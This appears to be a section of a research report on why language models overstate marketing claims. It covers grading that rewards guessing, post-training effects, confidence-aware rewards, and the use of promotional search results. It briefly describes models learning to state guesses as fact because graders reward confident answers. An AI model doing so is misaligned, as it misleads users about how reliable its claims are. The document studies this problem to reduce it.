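Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

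$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 0.5, penalty 1 | Threshold 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher than "I don't know" only when wrong answers aren't penalized. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, even an answer with a 60% chance of being right isn't worth giving.

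The argument explains why a model might guess, but the model's answer probabilities can stay calibrated when it does, as in the birthday example. The main effect would be on verbal confidence, because readers can't tell a bare guess from a well-supported answer. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives and did not train one model with penalties and another without, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence in deployed models comes from grading.

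When a model guesses about a little-known product, its best guess may be whatever sellers have repeated most often. Grading could then lead the model to state that marketing claim as fact, even if it rates the claim only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

### How post-training can amplify or hide the crawl's effect

Post-training changes a model that already has tendencies from pretraining, so the two causes of overconfidence can interact. For example, post-training might double the log-odds of the model's answers, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. The table applies this doubling to probabilities of "dent-proof" from the earlier example with marketing pages and reviews.

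| | Less influence from marketing | More influence from marketing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, before post-training | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25 points |
| First pair, after post-training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 40 points |
| Second pair, before post-training | 0.900 | 0.944 | 4 points |
| Second pair, after post-training | 0.988 | 0.997 | 1 point |

Post-training amplifies the effect of marketing in the first pair but nearly hides it in the second, because both models in that pair are already close to certainty. Testing only finished assistants could therefore miss or overstate the crawl's effect.

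Post-training can also remove what a model learned from bad text. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some such errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can target these falsehoods because they are well known. Listing and correcting false claims about thousands of bottles, supplements and software packages would be much harder.

The available experiments suggest that some effects of pretraining survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, differences caused by the pretraining text shrank but remained after post-training. In the TracVC study, the later stages of post-training rarely changed which kind of document was measured as more influential. Neither study tested marketing text.

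### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewards help to cause overconfidence, better rewards might reduce it. Leng and colleagues tried two changes to the standard procedure. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5).$$

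Here $\hat{r}$ is the score for the answer without its confidence figure, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%, so high confidence gives it a lower final score than low confidence does.

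Leng and colleagues tested both changes on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six datasets. Both changes reduced ECE without a general loss of accuracy. Compared with standard training, the retrained reward model lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The adjusted score doesn't reward exact honesty, however. Because $r$ changes linearly with $s$, a model earns the most by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one. A penalty based on the Brier score avoids this problem. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for stating $s$ is

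$$p\,(1-s)^2 + (1-p)\,s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = p$. The disadvantage is that such a penalty requires knowing which answers are right, whereas the methods that Leng and colleagues propose need only the reward model. Ulmer and colleagues describe another project that directly rewards agreement between stated confidence and correctness.

The main obstacle to correcting overconfidence about marketing claims is the lack of verified answers. A reward model trained on the same web text might score "the Tarn doesn't dent" as a good answer and so reward high confidence in it. Developers would need independent product tests to correct this.

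Adjusting the temperature after training has a similar limit. A single temperature can't reduce a model's confidence about supplements without also reducing it about capital cities. Luo and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each academic subject, and developers could do the same for products, but the base model would be a poor reference for setting those temperatures wherever marketing text had made it overconfident. The adjustment also changes only the probabilities, so the user would still read "the steel doesn't dent" unless the developer displayed the corrected probability or trained the assistant to express it in words.

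### Promotional pages read during a search

A model with web search can repeat a marketing claim that was never in its training data. It sends a query to a search engine, receives the text of some results in its prompt, and writes an answer based on them. The filters that developers apply to pretraining data don't screen these results. If the Tarn went on sale after the model's training ended, everything the model states about the bottle might come from the maker's page.

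*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how search affects accuracy and stated confidence. The latest version uses tests from August 2026. Four models answered 783 factual questions about events before their training ended, first without search and then with up to two searches allowed.

| | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
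| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made all four models more accurate. Kale also concludes that search made them systematically overconfident, but the reported figures don't support that. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 86.8% of the time, so it could be at most 13.2 points overconfident on average, even if it always stated 100% confidence. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain its ECE of 0.21 (21 points), and the same is true of the other three models. Either the models were also underconfident on many answers or the reported figures contain an error.

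Other numbers in the paper also conflict. A breakdown of the answers for which GPT-5 searched implies that it got at most 47% of all the questions right without search, far below the 75.5% in the main results. It is plausible that search improves accuracy, but its effect on calibration needs another test.

Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training ended, such as who holds a particular office. With search, the models got 61% to 71% right. When Kale instead gave them a summary of the top two Google results, accuracy rose to 85% to 91%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but the comparison shows that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how it finds its sources.

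Two annotators examined a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. They attributed roughly 40% to 50% of the wrong answers about recent facts to outdated, low-quality or insufficient pages. They did not record whether the pages were promotional or AI-generated, and questions about officeholders are less likely than product questions to lead to a sales page.

A search assistant is likely to come across AI-generated marketing pages. In Bing's results for how-to questions, He and Govindan found that some sites were machine-written and most had a financial incentive. If several pages paraphrase one claim from a product's maker, the assistant may treat them as independent confirmation. The risk is greatest for new products because they may have no independent reviews.

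Comparing an assistant's answers with search on and off would help show whether its overconfidence comes from search or training. If it is overconfident about the Tarn only when it can search, the likely cause is the pages it retrieves, and the obvious remedy is to select better sources. If it is just as overconfident without search, the cause lies in its training, though this comparison alone can't distinguish pretraining from post-training.
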